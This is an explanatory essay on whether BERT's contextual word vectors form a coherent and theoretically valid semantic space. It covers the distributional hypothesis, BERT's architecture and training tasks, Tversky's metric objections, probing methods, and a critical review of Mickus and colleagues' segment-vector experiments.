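# Do contextual language models such as BERT produce a coherent and theoretically valid semantic space?

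## From one vector per word to one vector per occurrence

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in October 2018. It computes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each word in a text, and the same word gets a different vector in another sentence. Linguists, psychologists and social scientists use the closeness of two vectors as a measure of how similar the words are in meaning. This practice began with earlier models that gave each word in the vocabulary one fixed vector. A partly mathematical theory explained why closeness between those vectors should reflect similarity in meaning, but it is much less clear whether that theory applies to BERT and its successors.

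### The distributional hypothesis

The theory begins with the observation that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis and usually trace it to the 1950s, to Zellig Harris in the United States and J. R. Firth in Britain. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) quotes Harris's short version, "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution." In his fuller version, if words A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, the contexts of A and B will often differ more too.

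The more famous line, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from Firth (1957), in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*, where it follows a discussion of the word "ass" and its habitual companions, such as "you silly" and "don't be such a". Firth also observed that cows keep company with milk and milking, while lionesses and tigresses do not. But the claim was modest. Such companions indicate part of a word's meaning, and Firth set them beside grammar, sound and the social situation of the speakers. Textbooks tend to cite the two linguists together. Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, read both closely and found two distinct and in many ways divergent theories, so the ancestry of word vectors is less tidy than the slogan suggests. What modern work needs from either of them is only the correlation, since that allows a researcher to count contexts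 and estimate similarity of meaning from the counts. (Philosophers still argue over whether the pattern of use is itself the meaning or merely a sign of it.)

The counting works as follows. Sahlgren gives an invented table of how often certain words occur in eight documents. Four of its rows are enough here, without the two documents that contain none of these four words:

| Word | Doc. 1 | Doc. 3 | Doc. 4 | Doc. 5 | Doc. 6 | Doc. 7 |
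|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| w4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| w2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| w8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Each row is a vector. The usual measure of closeness between two rows is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, multiply the rows entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors (a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For w3 and w4:

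cos(w3, w4) = (1·3 + 2·1 + 5·2) / (√30 · √15) = 15 / 21.2 ≈ 0.71

The words w2 and w3 have no document in common, so their cosine is 0. The cosine of w2 and w8 is 0.95, even though w8 occurs seven times and w2 only four, because dividing by the vectors' lengths removes the effect of overall frequency in a table like this one. Counts are never negative, so these cosines range from 0 to 1. Vectors with negative entries can have cosines as low as −1.

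A word's neighbours depend a good deal on what the columns stand for. Sahlgren built two models from the same ten million words of English school texts. When the columns were passages of about 150 words, the neighbours of "knife" included "cut" and "blade", but also "noni" and "nimuk", the names of a boy and his dog in a story about a knife. When Sahlgren instead counted the words within two places of "knife", the neighbours included "spoon", "hammer" and "shovel". The first model groups words that occur together, and the second groups words that could replace one another. Only the second kind of closeness looks much like similarity of meaning in the everyday sense.

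A semantic space is a collection of such vectors in which closeness is meant to reflect similarity of meaning. In *Distributional Semantics and Linguistic Theory*, Boleda (2020) illustrates this with a two-dimensional toy space, where the cosine is 0.99 between "post-doc" and "student" and 0.37 between "post-doc" and "wealth". Real spaces of this kind often have 300 to 400 dimensions.

### Static embeddings

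In the 2010s, methods based on prediction largely replaced methods based on counting. The best known, word2vec (2013), trains a small neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, to predict a word's neighbours from the word, or the word from its neighbours. The numbers the network assigns to each word serve as that word's vector, or embedding. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) explains that these vectors still fit the distributional hypothesis because words that share contexts have to support the same predictions, so training moves them to similar places in the space. Some directions in the space are also regular. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen".

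Models such as word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word type (the word as a dictionary item) one fixed vector. "Bank" has a single vector for both the side of a river and the financial institution. A static embedding combines all of a word's occurrences, meaning its individual uses in sentences, and usually favours the most common sense. Boleda gives the example of "cut", whose neighbours in a real static space include "rip", "chop", "slash" and "scissors". These neighbours hardly reflect the sense in which governments cut costs. Adding the vector for "cost" shifts the result towards words like "save" and "pay", so researchers could recover some of the context by combining vectors afterwards.

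They could also give each occurrence its own vector from the start. In 1998, Hinrich Schütze computed one vector for each sentence containing a word, then looked for clusters that might correspond to the word's senses. The idea is twenty years older than BERT, but according to Boleda, using a single vector for all of a word's uses remained by far the most common approach.

Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, point out that the river and money senses of "bank" can be divided further, for example into the bank as a corporation and the bank as a building, and then into shades of meaning that may belong to only one sentence. Because a contextual model computes a new vector for each occurrence, it doesn't have to stop at a fixed list of senses, as a dictionary does.

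### One word's path through BERT

A contextual embedding is a vector that a model computes for one occurrence of a word, using the whole input. ELMo, a 2018 model, produced such vectors by joining the outputs of two networks, one processing the sentence from left to right and the other from right to left. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used a single network that draws on the context on both sides of a word at once. This network is a Transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*.

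Mickus and colleagues use the two-sentence input "My dog barks. It is a pooch." We can follow the steps by tracing what happens to "dog".

First, a program splits the text into subwords, units from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words like "dog" stay whole, but a rarer word such as "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less". The "##" shows that the fragment continues a word. The program also adds a marker at the start of the input and another at the end of each sentence. Counting from zero, "dog" is now item 2 in a sequence of twelve.

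Next, BERT looks up three vectors for the item and adds them:

x = word vector for "dog" + vector for position 2 + vector for the first segment

For "pooch" the sum would contain the vectors for position 9 and for the second segment. Of the three vectors in the sum, only the word vector has anything to do with what "dog" means, and it is static, identical for every "dog" in every text. The position vector is included because the later steps would otherwise ignore word order. Vaswani and colleagues computed position vectors from sine and cosine waves, whereas BERT learns them in training. The segment vector marks which of the two sentences the item belongs to.

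The sum enters the first of a stack of layers, and here context comes in, through a mechanism called attention. For every item the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the item's vector by a matrix of learned numbers. The weight that item j receives in the new vector for item i depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (query_i · key_j / √d)

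The softmax function turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. Here d is the number of entries in a key. The output for "dog" is the weighted sum of the values of all twelve items, including its own. The smaller version of BERT does this twelve times in parallel in each layer, with different matrices each time and d = 64, then joins the twelve results into one vector and multiplies it by one more matrix.

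The layer does not put this output in place of the old vector. It adds the two together, a step known as a residual connection, and then applies layer normalisation: subtract the mean of the vector's entries, divide by their standard deviation, and rescale each entry by learned amounts. In short:

new vector = LayerNorm(x + Attention(x))

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) describes this order, addition first and normalisation second, as the one used in the original Transformer and in BERT. A small feed-forward network then transforms each item separately, and another addition and normalisation complete the layer.

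The residual connection carries much of an item's own vector through each attention step. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split the output of the whole attention step, including the residual connection and normalisation, into the part that comes from the item's own vector and the part that comes from all the others, and compared the lengths of the two parts. Over 992 Wikipedia passages, the context's share in each attention step of the smaller BERT averaged 18.8 per cent, with a range from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent. Attention weights alone, which were all that many early studies of BERT looked at, would have put the average at 97.1 per cent. The analysis leaves out the feed-forward networks. Still, "dog" comes out of any one layer mostly as it went in, with some of the position and segment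 vectors from the initial sum, and context accumulates gradually over the layers.

The smaller model has twelve layers, each giving a vector of 768 numbers for every item, and the larger one has twenty-four, with vectors of 1,024 numbers. An occurrence therefore has no single "BERT vector". Devlin and colleagues tried several candidates as the input to a second network that had to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the initial sums scored 91.0, the last layer 94.9, the second-to-last 95.6, and the last four layers joined end to end 96.1. Where a word had split into subwords, they used the vector of the first piece. Later researchers have not all made these choices in the same way. Mickus and colleagues used the last layer of the larger model.

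### The two training tasks

All the learned numbers come from training on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with two tasks.

In masked-word prediction, the training program picks 15 per cent of the subwords at random, and the model has to predict the originals. The program replaces 80 per cent of the chosen subwords with a special mask marker and leaves 10 per cent unchanged. It replaces the other 10 per cent with random words, so that "my dog is hairy" might become "my dog is apple". The program uses this mixture because the mask marker never appears in ordinary text, and a model that made predictions only at the marker might compute poor vectors everywhere else. Since any subword might be the one to predict, the model has to maintain what Devlin and colleagues call "a distributional contextual representation of every input token."

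The word "distributional" is fair up to a point. BERT is trained to guess missing words from their surroundings, which is very close to Firth's idea that a word is known by the company it keeps, and word2vec was trained in a similar way. But in normal use nearly every word is visible and fits its sentence, and Kobayashi and colleagues note that BERT has mostly learned to reproduce such words. That would help explain why each layer preserves so much of the original vector.

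The other task is next-sentence prediction. The model receives two stretches of text and classifies the second as either the real continuation of the first or a random piece from elsewhere. Half the training pairs are real and half are random. For example, "The man went to the store" is followed by "he bought a gallon of milk" in a real pair and by "penguins are flightless birds" in a random one. BERT reached 97 to 98 per cent accuracy at this. The model has segment vectors because its input comes in pairs, and Mickus and colleagues show that a trace of them remains in the final output. The task is dispensable, since RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, did without it. When Devlin and colleagues removed it from BERT, accuracy at judging whether a sentence answers a question fell from 88.4 to 84.9 per cent, but accuracy at recognising paraphrases barely changed.

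Neither task scores the model on the distances between its vectors. If words with similar meanings end up close together, that is a by-product of training, so researchers need to explain why it should happen or check that it does.

### Where the older theory stops

Mickus and colleagues list several such explanations for static embeddings. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec-style embeddings are equivalent to tables of counts, which ties them directly to the arithmetic of the table above. Others used the same tools of matrix algebra to derive further properties, such as how the vectors should depend linearly on one another. All of these results treat the embeddings as a matrix with one row per word type.

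BERT does contain a matrix like that, made up of the static word vectors that go into the initial sum, but researchers are rarely interested in those. The contextual vectors form a table with one row for each word occurrence in whatever text someone runs through the model, and changing a neighbouring sentence can change a row. The old theorems do not apply to such a table as they stand.

The hypothesis is also hard to apply to a single occurrence, because a word's distribution is the whole range of contexts in which it occurs, and a single occurrence has only one. It is therefore unclear what distribution the vector for "dog" in one sentence could summarise, beyond what training has stored in the network. Mickus and colleagues report that Matthijs Westera and Gemma Boleda count only representations that do not vary with context as distributional semantics. Researchers can average a word's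 contextual vectors to get one vector per word, but they then lose the distinction between the two meanings of "bank" that made contextual embeddings attractive.

These problems extend beyond BERT. With 110 million adjustable numbers in its smaller version and 340 million in its larger one, BERT is far from the strongest language model in 2026, though it remains a common tool in language research. But virtually all current language models are also Transformers and compute a vector for each occurrence of a word. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes the same weighted averaging at their core, except that leading models such as GPT and LLaMA normalise before the attention step instead of after it. A larger difference is that most of today's models learn by predicting the next word, and each item draws only on the items before it. In "the bank of the river", BERT's vector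 for "bank" can reflect the river, but the vector in one of these newer models cannot, because "river" comes later.

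## What would make a vector space a semantic space

Researchers need a standard to judge whether the distances between BERT's vectors follow meaning. Mickus and colleagues take theirs from older distributional models. They expect similar words to have similar vectors and only differences in meaning to affect a vector. *On the Status of Word Embeddings as Implementations of the Distributional Hypothesis*, a 2022 thesis talk by Mickus, gives a longer list of requirements that applies to dictionaries as well as vectors. If one theory treats "ducks" and "geese" as similar, another shouldn't treat them as unrelated. A representation of meaning should be distinguishable from other things, as a definition is from a string of random words. It should also fit the predictions of its own theory and leave out irrelevant information, just as a definition need not include the price of the dictionary.

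Most of this comes down to four conditions:

1. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors.
2. Only a difference in meaning changes a vector.
3. Distances are comparable from one input to another and from one model to another.
4. Distances agree with a measure of meaning that does not come from the vectors themselves.

When a change in the surrounding text moves BERT's vector for "dog", the movement should reflect at least a slight change in what "dog" means there. A movement that depends on whether the word is in the first or second sentence of the input doesn't meet this requirement. Mickus and colleagues tested for this kind of movement.

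Distances in two spaces can be comparable even if the coordinates differ, because rotating a whole space changes its coordinates but not the distances between its vectors. *Cross-Lingual BERT Contextual Embedding Space Mapping with Isotropic and Isometric Conditions* (2021) defines two spaces as isometric if the relative distances among their vectors are identical.

### Coherence and validity

A vector space can be perfectly coherent internally and still have nothing to do with meaning. Suppose a program represents each word by 26 numbers that count how often each letter of the alphabet occurs in it. "Ship" and "shop" share three of their four letters, so their cosine is 0.75. "Ship" and "hips" have a cosine of 1, and "ship" and "boat" have a cosine of 0. "Ship" gets the same vector in every text, and anyone who repeats the count will get the same distances. This space meets all four conditions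 if "meaning" is replaced with "letters".

Such a space is coherent but not valid as a semantic space, because it doesn't represent what it should according to the theory of meaning. However, a valid space must be coherent. If "dog" and "pooch" are close in one part of the input and far apart in another, though their meanings haven't changed, at least one of the distances is wrong.

Mickus compared distances between word vectors with distances between dictionary definitions in five languages, using spelling-based vectors as a control. Word2vec matched the definitions better than the control did, but the correlations were low and some were slightly negative. This may be partly because the distance between definitions was the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. By that measure, "the fifth day of the week" is very close to "the sixth day of the week", but two good definitions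 of the same word could be far apart.

A standard of comparison can also be too closely related to the model it is used to test. *Geometry of Semantic Space* (Bounias and Ploux, 2026) compared CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, with a network of words that occur together unusually often in about ten million sentences from a French public consultation. The two agreed on the closest neighbours of a given group of words, such as "ice floe" and "melt", but the agreement faded after the first ten or fifteen groups. Across about 1,100 groups, the correlation between distance in the network and cosine in CamemBERT was only −0.137, where a strongly negative figure would mean agreement. Bounias and Ploux regard the network as the better picture of meaning. But the network, like CamemBERT, is derived from word co-occurrence, so the comparison cannot show which of the two is wrong, and even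 close agreement would have been weak evidence that either represents meaning.

Physical quantities avoid this problem because their true distances are known. One kilometre is the same length as 1,000 metres, whatever words surround it. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested current embedding models, which give whole phrases vectors, on measurements of mass, distance, time and volume. Similarity between the vectors depended strongly on shared wording rather than on the quantities. The result covers only a narrow part of language, but one in which a wrong distance is hard to justify.

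### How much a distance should tell

A space can agree with a measure of meaning loosely or strictly. Harris's version of the distributional hypothesis is only about the order of differences, or which words differ more, so a space could get the order right and still get the sizes of the differences wrong. Semantic isometry, a correspondence between distances in the space and differences in meaning, is stricter when it requires the distances to be proportional to the differences. Order is enough for listing a word's nearest neighbours, but reporting that a word's meaning changed twice as much in one decade as in another requires something close to proportionality.

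A space can put distances in the right order without getting their proportions right. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) found this for the years 1900 to 1999. The vectors for the years lie along a curve, and distances along it put pairs of years in almost the same order as the calendar does, with a rank correlation near 1. But the curve stretches the more recent years, so equal gaps on the calendar are not equal gaps in the space. The paper's explanation is that similarity of meaning is much richer than a simple number line. Perhaps recent years differ more in meaning, in which case the stretching is not an error and the calendar was the wrong thing to compare the distances with.

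### Tversky's objections

All of this takes for granted that differences in meaning behave like distances. The psychologist Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human judgements of similarity often don't. A distance has to satisfy three axioms:

- Minimality: the distance from a thing to itself is zero, and no distance is smaller.
- Symmetry: the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a.
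- The triangle inequality: the distance from a to c is never greater than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c.

Tversky's best evidence is against symmetry. He gave 69 Israeli students 21 pairs of countries, one more prominent than the other, and asked which order they preferred for the comparison. Sixty-six preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three preferred the reverse. For every pair, most students made the more prominent country the point of reference. Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the order of the two countries reversed between groups. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the prominent one to the less prominent.

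Tversky explained this by treating each thing as a set of features:

S(a, b) = θ·f(shared) − α·f(only a) − β·f(only b)

Here f measures how prominent a group of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. People asked how similar a is to b concentrate on a, so α is larger than β. In an invented example, the features North Korea and China share have a prominence of 4, North Korea's own features 2 and China's own features 8, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, and that of China to North Korea is 4 − 4 − 0.5 = −0.5. The asymmetry disappears if α and β are equal, as Tversky expected when people judge how similar two things are to each other. He also regarded symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings, so the objection is less damaging to studies that use undirected ratings.

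The case against the triangle inequality is weaker. In Tversky's 1977 example, Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba resembles Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica hardly resembles Russia. Tversky conceded that such examples "do not necessarily refute the triangle inequality". The axiom is also hard to test because dissimilarity ratings have no natural zero. Dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 5 violate it, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it.

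Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, got round this with a rule from the psychologist Roger Shepard, by which similarity falls exponentially with distance. The triangle inequality then becomes a claim about similarities between 0 and 1:

Sim(A, C) ≥ Sim(A, B) × Sim(B, C)

For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41.4 per cent of 191 participants gave ratings that broke this rule, against 25 per cent expected by chance. For razor, knife and fork, 59.4 per cent of 197 participants did. Violations were significantly above chance in 4 of the 19 country triples and 10 of the 21 others. When Yearsley and colleagues left out the ratings that made a violation impossible, the number of significant country triples was no longer clearly above chance, but the result for the other triples held up. They had chosen all the triples because they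 expected violations, so the figures show that people sometimes break the rule, but not how often they do. The argument also depends on Shepard's rule.

Satisfying the metric axioms would prove very little. As Tversky pointed out, they hold if every pair of different things is 1 apart, and a space like that would contain no information about which words are similar.

### Cosine and the triangle inequality

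Cosine has a triangle problem of its own, which comes from the formula and has nothing to do with psychology. Researchers often turn cosine similarity into a distance by subtracting it from 1. Take three vectors pointing at 0, 45 and 90 degrees:

| Pair | 1 − cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and 45° | 0.293 | 45° |
| 45° and 90° | 0.293 | 45° |
| 0° and 90° | 1 | 90° |

For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two shorter distances by 1 − cosine add up to 0.586, but the distance from the first vector to the last is 1, so the triangle inequality fails. It holds for angles, because the two 45-degree angles add up to 90. *Hilbert Exclusion* (2016) notes that the angle is a proper distance and gives the same rank order as cosine. A word therefore has the same nearest neighbours under both measures, but the ratios between distances differ. The vectors at 0 and 90 degrees are twice as far apart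 as those at 0 and 45 by angle, and 3.4 times as far apart by 1 − cosine.

The triangle inequality for angles also limits how dissimilar two vectors can be when both are similar to a third. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) gives a formula for this limit. If Jamaica and Russia each have a cosine of 0.9 with Cuba, their cosine with each other must be at least 0.62. If each has a cosine of 0.7 with Cuba, the minimum is −0.02, so the two can be unrelated. Even fixed vectors can therefore represent Tversky's example, as long as neither country is too similar to Cuba.

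### Word associations in BERT

A contextual model is less constrained, because it computes new vectors for each sentence. Cosine is symmetric for any two vectors, but "North Korea is similar to China" and "China is similar to North Korea" produce different pairs of vectors, and their cosines can differ. *Word associations and the distance properties of context-aware word embeddings* (Rodriguez and Merlo, 2020) uses this to look for Tversky's effects in the smaller BERT, putting an updated version of his 21 country pairs into three sentence frames. People prefer the order with the more prominent country second. The cosine was at least as high in that order as in the reverse for 16 pairs with "is similar to", 14 with "is roughly" and 12 with "is essentially". Chance would give 10 or 11, so only the result for "is similar to" is at all impressive.

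The result was the opposite for common nouns and verbs. Rodriguez and Merlo used 652 pairs of a general and a more specific word, and expected people to prefer sentences like "A dog is essentially an animal". BERT's cosines were higher for the unnatural order, as in "An animal is essentially a dog", averaging 0.455 against 0.447. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. BERT's similarities therefore depend on word order, but not reliably in the way that human judgements do.

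Rodriguez and Merlo tested the triangle inequality with word associations, the first words that come to mind when people see a cue. "Asteroid" evokes "belt" and "belt" evokes "buckle", but "asteroid" and "buckle" have little connection. Of 12,664 such three-word chains in a large collection of American responses, only 263 had a link between the two ends. They counted a violation in BERT when both neighbouring pairs had a cosine above a threshold and the cosine between the two ends fell below it. At high thresholds, BERT's violations matched those in the human data well, although BERT generally linked the ends too often.

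They concluded that BERT's space violates the triangle inequality, as human associations do, but the test doesn't establish this. Cosines of 0.7, 0.7 and 0 would count as a violation at a threshold of 0.6, yet three fixed vectors can have cosines very close to these while the angles between them satisfy the inequality. Each pair also had its own sentence, so "belt" had one vector next to "asteroid" and another next to "buckle", and there was no single triangle to measure. It is more interesting that BERT can represent two kinds of belt, though this doesn't establish that it separates them by meaning.

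Association also differs from similarity. People associate "asteroid" with "belt", but an asteroid doesn't resemble a belt. In a separate test, Rodriguez and Merlo compared people's responses with the static word vectors that BERT looks up before it processes any context. The most common human response was the cue's nearest neighbour for 13 per cent of cues, or 24 per cent after they merged forms such as "see" and "sees". That is respectable for a model that was never trained on the task, but it is little evidence about contextual embeddings, and a perfect score would have required "belt" to be the nearest neighbour of "asteroid".

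### Are "hot" and "cold" similar?

The same difficulty is greater with opposites. "Hot" and "cold" fit into many of the same sentences, about soup, weather or bath water, so the distributional hypothesis predicts similar vectors. They also share nearly all of their meaning, since both describe temperature, but swapping one for the other can reverse a sentence's meaning. In Rodriguez and Merlo's examples, the five static vectors nearest to "necessary" included "unnecessary", which ranked ahead of "appropriate".

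Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the researcher means by "similar". Someone sorting texts by topic wants "hot" and "cold" close together, but someone checking whether two weather reports agree wants them far apart. A single number for each pair cannot satisfy both, so the requirement that similar words get similar vectors has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies the kind of similarity.

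### Why a probe does not settle the matter

Many studies of what word vectors contain use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property of a word, such as its part of speech, from its vector. Probes often reach high accuracy, but they don't measure distances between vectors, so their accuracy alone doesn't show that the geometry of the space reflects the property.

A probe may succeed because of what it learned in training rather than what the vectors encode. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that memorises that "walk" is a verb, without using anything in the vector about the word's role in the sentence. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word type a random part-of-speech label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these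 labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its accuracy on the real task and on this control task.

On vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on random ones. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. It was barely better at the real task and learned the random labels almost as well. Which layer looked better also depended on the measure. The second layer gave the linear probe slightly lower accuracy (96.6 per cent) but higher selectivity (31.4).

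*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks make memorising unusually easy because they remove ambiguity. "Love", for example, can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the vectors came from an untrained model, so the score reflects the vectors as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not isolate what the probe contributed.

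Even a perfectly selective probe would leave the question of distance open. Suppose that the third number in a vector is positive for nouns and negative for verbs, and consider three words:

- noun A: (10, 10, 0.5)
- noun B: (10, −10, 0.5)
- verb C: (10, 10, −0.5)

A probe can separate the nouns from the verb without error using only the third number. But the cosine between A and C, a noun and a verb, is 0.998, while the cosine between the two nouns is 0.001, so grouping the words by distance would put a noun with a verb. A trained probe can use only the numbers that help, whereas cosine uses all of them and is affected most by the largest. Mickus and colleagues measured distances directly instead of training probes, because of the criticism that probes can interfere with studying the vectors themselves.

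## Whether a word's occurrences stay together across sentence positions

In a two-sentence input, BERT adds one segment vector to every word of the first sentence and a different one to every word of the second. "Dog" means the same in both places, so if only meaning should affect a word's vector, the vectors for "dog" should not depend on which sentence it is in. Mickus and colleagues call this property cross-sentence coherence. To test for it, they ran books from the Gutenberg collection, excluding Shakespeare and the Bible, through the larger BERT two consecutive sentences at a time. They used only the last layer and mostly compared subwords rather than whole words.

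### How tightly a word's vectors cluster

They began by checking whether the occurrences of a word form a cluster at all, using a measure called the silhouette score. Let a be an occurrence's distance from the average vector of its own word type, and b its distance from the nearest average of any other type:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Scores run from −1 to 1. An occurrence of "dog" that lies 6 units from the average "dog" and 8 from the average "cat" scores (8 − 6) / 8 = 0.25. If the distances were swapped, it would score −0.25 and fit better with the occurrences of "cat". The standard version uses the average distance to every member of a cluster, which takes too long to compute with so many vectors. Measuring the distance to the cluster's average is quicker but doesn't account for the cluster's shape. If a word has two unrelated meanings, its average may lie in a gap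 between them where the word has hardly any occurrences.

Of all occurrences, 25.9 per cent had a negative score, meaning that they fitted another word type better than their own. For 10 per cent of types, every occurrence had a negative score. The mean score was 0.06 and the median 0.08, so even positive scores were often close to zero. On the whole, occurrences were closer to the average for their own type than to that of the nearest other type, by 0.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d = −0.121). The paper describes the distances as "only 12% lower", which is a mistake because Cohen's d measures a difference in standard deviations, not a percentage.

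These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because each occurrence is compared with the nearest of thousands of other word types, which may be a close synonym. An occurrence of "pooch" that lies nearer to the average "dog" than to the average "pooch" counts as a failure, though it would do little harm in a semantic space. Some of the spread also comes from words with several meanings. In a sample of 10,000 occurrences, scores fell as the word's frequency and its number of Wiktionary definitions rose. Words with a single meaning scored higher than the others (d = 0.236), but many of their occurrences still had negative scores.

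BERT's average vectors matched human ratings of word similarity better than word2vec's vectors did. Across 2,290 pairs of English words, the cosine between vectors had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.705 for BERT and 0.669 for word2vec. But averaging would hide any effect of sentence position, because most words occur about equally often in first and second sentences.

### How a segment vector can reach the output

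Mickus and colleagues had a specific reason to expect such an effect. Every sub-layer of BERT, whether attention or feed-forward, adds its result to the vector it received and then normalises the sum. Write i for the word and position vectors together and s for the segment vector, so that the first sub-layer receives i + s:

output = LayerNorm(Sub(i + s) + i + s)

Let m and σ be the mean and standard deviation used in the normalisation, g the learned gain that multiplies each entry and b the learned bias added to it. Written out, with the segment vector on its own at the end:

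output = b + (g/σ) · (Sub(i + s) + i − m) + (g/σ) · s

The next sub-layer adds this whole output to its own result and normalises again, which rescales the last term a second time. After L sub-layers:

final output = everything else + (g₁ · g₂ · … · g_L) / (σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σ_L) · s

The larger BERT has 24 layers of two sub-layers each, so L is 48. The gains are the same for every word, and each standard deviation is a single number, so it changes only the length of the last term. All the words in a first sentence therefore receive an extra vector in the same direction, and all the words in a second sentence receive one in a different direction.

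A toy case in two dimensions shows what this could do to similarity. Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "pooch" (0.96, 0.28), and suppose that being in the second sentence adds (0, 1):

| Pair | Vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "pooch", both in the first sentence | (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 |
| "dog" in the first, "dog" in the second | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| "dog" and "pooch", both in the second | (1, 1) and (0.96, 1.28) | 0.99 |

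"Dog" in the first sentence is now closer to "pooch" beside it than to "dog" in the second sentence. The shift is as long as the word vector itself, which is far longer than any shift anyone has shown for BERT.

The algebra proves that the final output contains the segment vector s as a term, but the output may not depend on s, because "everything else" contains Sub(i + s), which also changes with s. If an early sub-layer produced −s along with its other results, the two would cancel and the formula would still be correct, so only measurement can show whether that happens.

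### First sentences against second sentences

For each word type, Mickus and colleagues divided the occurrences into those from first sentences and those from second sentences, and computed the average vector of each group. They then measured the mean squared distance from each group's members to their own average and to the other group's average. They reasoned that if BERT compensated for the segment vectors, the two distances should be about equal. Instead, occurrences were closer to their own group's average, with a d of −0.527, a much larger effect than in the clustering test. The difference was smallest for very frequent items such as punctuation, "the" and common word endings.

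This comparison has a serious flaw. The average of a group is the point with the smallest mean squared distance to its members, so a group's own average always fits at least as well as any other point. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, 1 and 3 in first sentences and 2 and 6 in second sentences. The averages are 2 and 4. The first group's mean squared distance is 1 from its own average and 5 from the other, and the difference of 4 is the squared gap between the averages. Two random halves of the same occurrences would nearly always show a gap as well.

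Chance alone would also produce the pattern for frequent words. If a word has n occurrences in each group and sentence position has no effect, the expected squared distance from an occurrence to the other group's average is (n + 1)/(n − 1) times that to its own group's average. This makes it three times as large with two occurrences per group, but only 2 per cent larger with a hundred. So even in a model without segment vectors, rare words would look incoherent and very frequent words almost coherent. Repeating the test with the occurrences divided at random would show how much of the 0.527 comes from sentence position, but Mickus and colleagues report no such control. This experiment alone therefore doesn't establish that the segment vector survives.

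Their next experiment did include a control, word2vec. They computed the cosine between each pair of words within a sentence, then compared the cosines from first and second sentences. They left out the marker at the start of the input, which only first sentences have. BERT's cosines were slightly higher in first sentences, with a d of 0.011, about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Word2vec has neither segments nor positions, so any difference in its cosines must come from the text, and its d was 0.002. Both differences were statistically significant, but that means little because the test treats the cosines as independent, and a 20-word sentence contributes 190 cosines computed from only 20 vectors.

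An effect of 0.011 is too small to matter in practice, but this test could easily miss a large shift, because a shift that two words share mostly disappears when they are compared with each other. In the toy case, moving both "dog" and "pooch" to the second sentence only raises the cosine between them from 0.96 to 0.99, even though the cosine between "dog" in the first sentence and "dog" in the second is 0.71. Mickus and colleagues also point out that the segment vectors may not be responsible for the effect. Every first sentence starts at the same position in the input, but a second sentence starts where the first one ends, so its words receive less predictable position vectors.

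### Pairs of sentences in one input

The largest effect came from comparing whole sentences. STS and SICK-R are collections of sentence pairs that people have rated for how closely related they are. Mickus and colleagues added up the word vectors in each sentence, took the cosine of the two sums, and computed the rank correlation between the cosines and the ratings. They did this once with both sentences in a single input and once with each sentence input separately. Skip-Thought, USE and InferSent are models that other researchers built specifically to produce sentence vectors.

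| Model | STS | SICK-R |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, both sentences in one input | 0.359 | 0.370 |
| BERT, one sentence per input | 0.482 | 0.587 |
| word2vec | 0.370 | 0.534 |
| Skip-Thought | 0.256 | 0.488 |
| USE | 0.667 | 0.690 |
| InferSent | 0.676 | 0.709 |

With one sentence per input, BERT did better than word2vec on both STS and SICK-R. With two, it did slightly worse on STS and much worse on SICK-R. Mickus and colleagues took this as support for their suspicion that BERT contains two semantic spaces, one for first sentences and one for second sentences.

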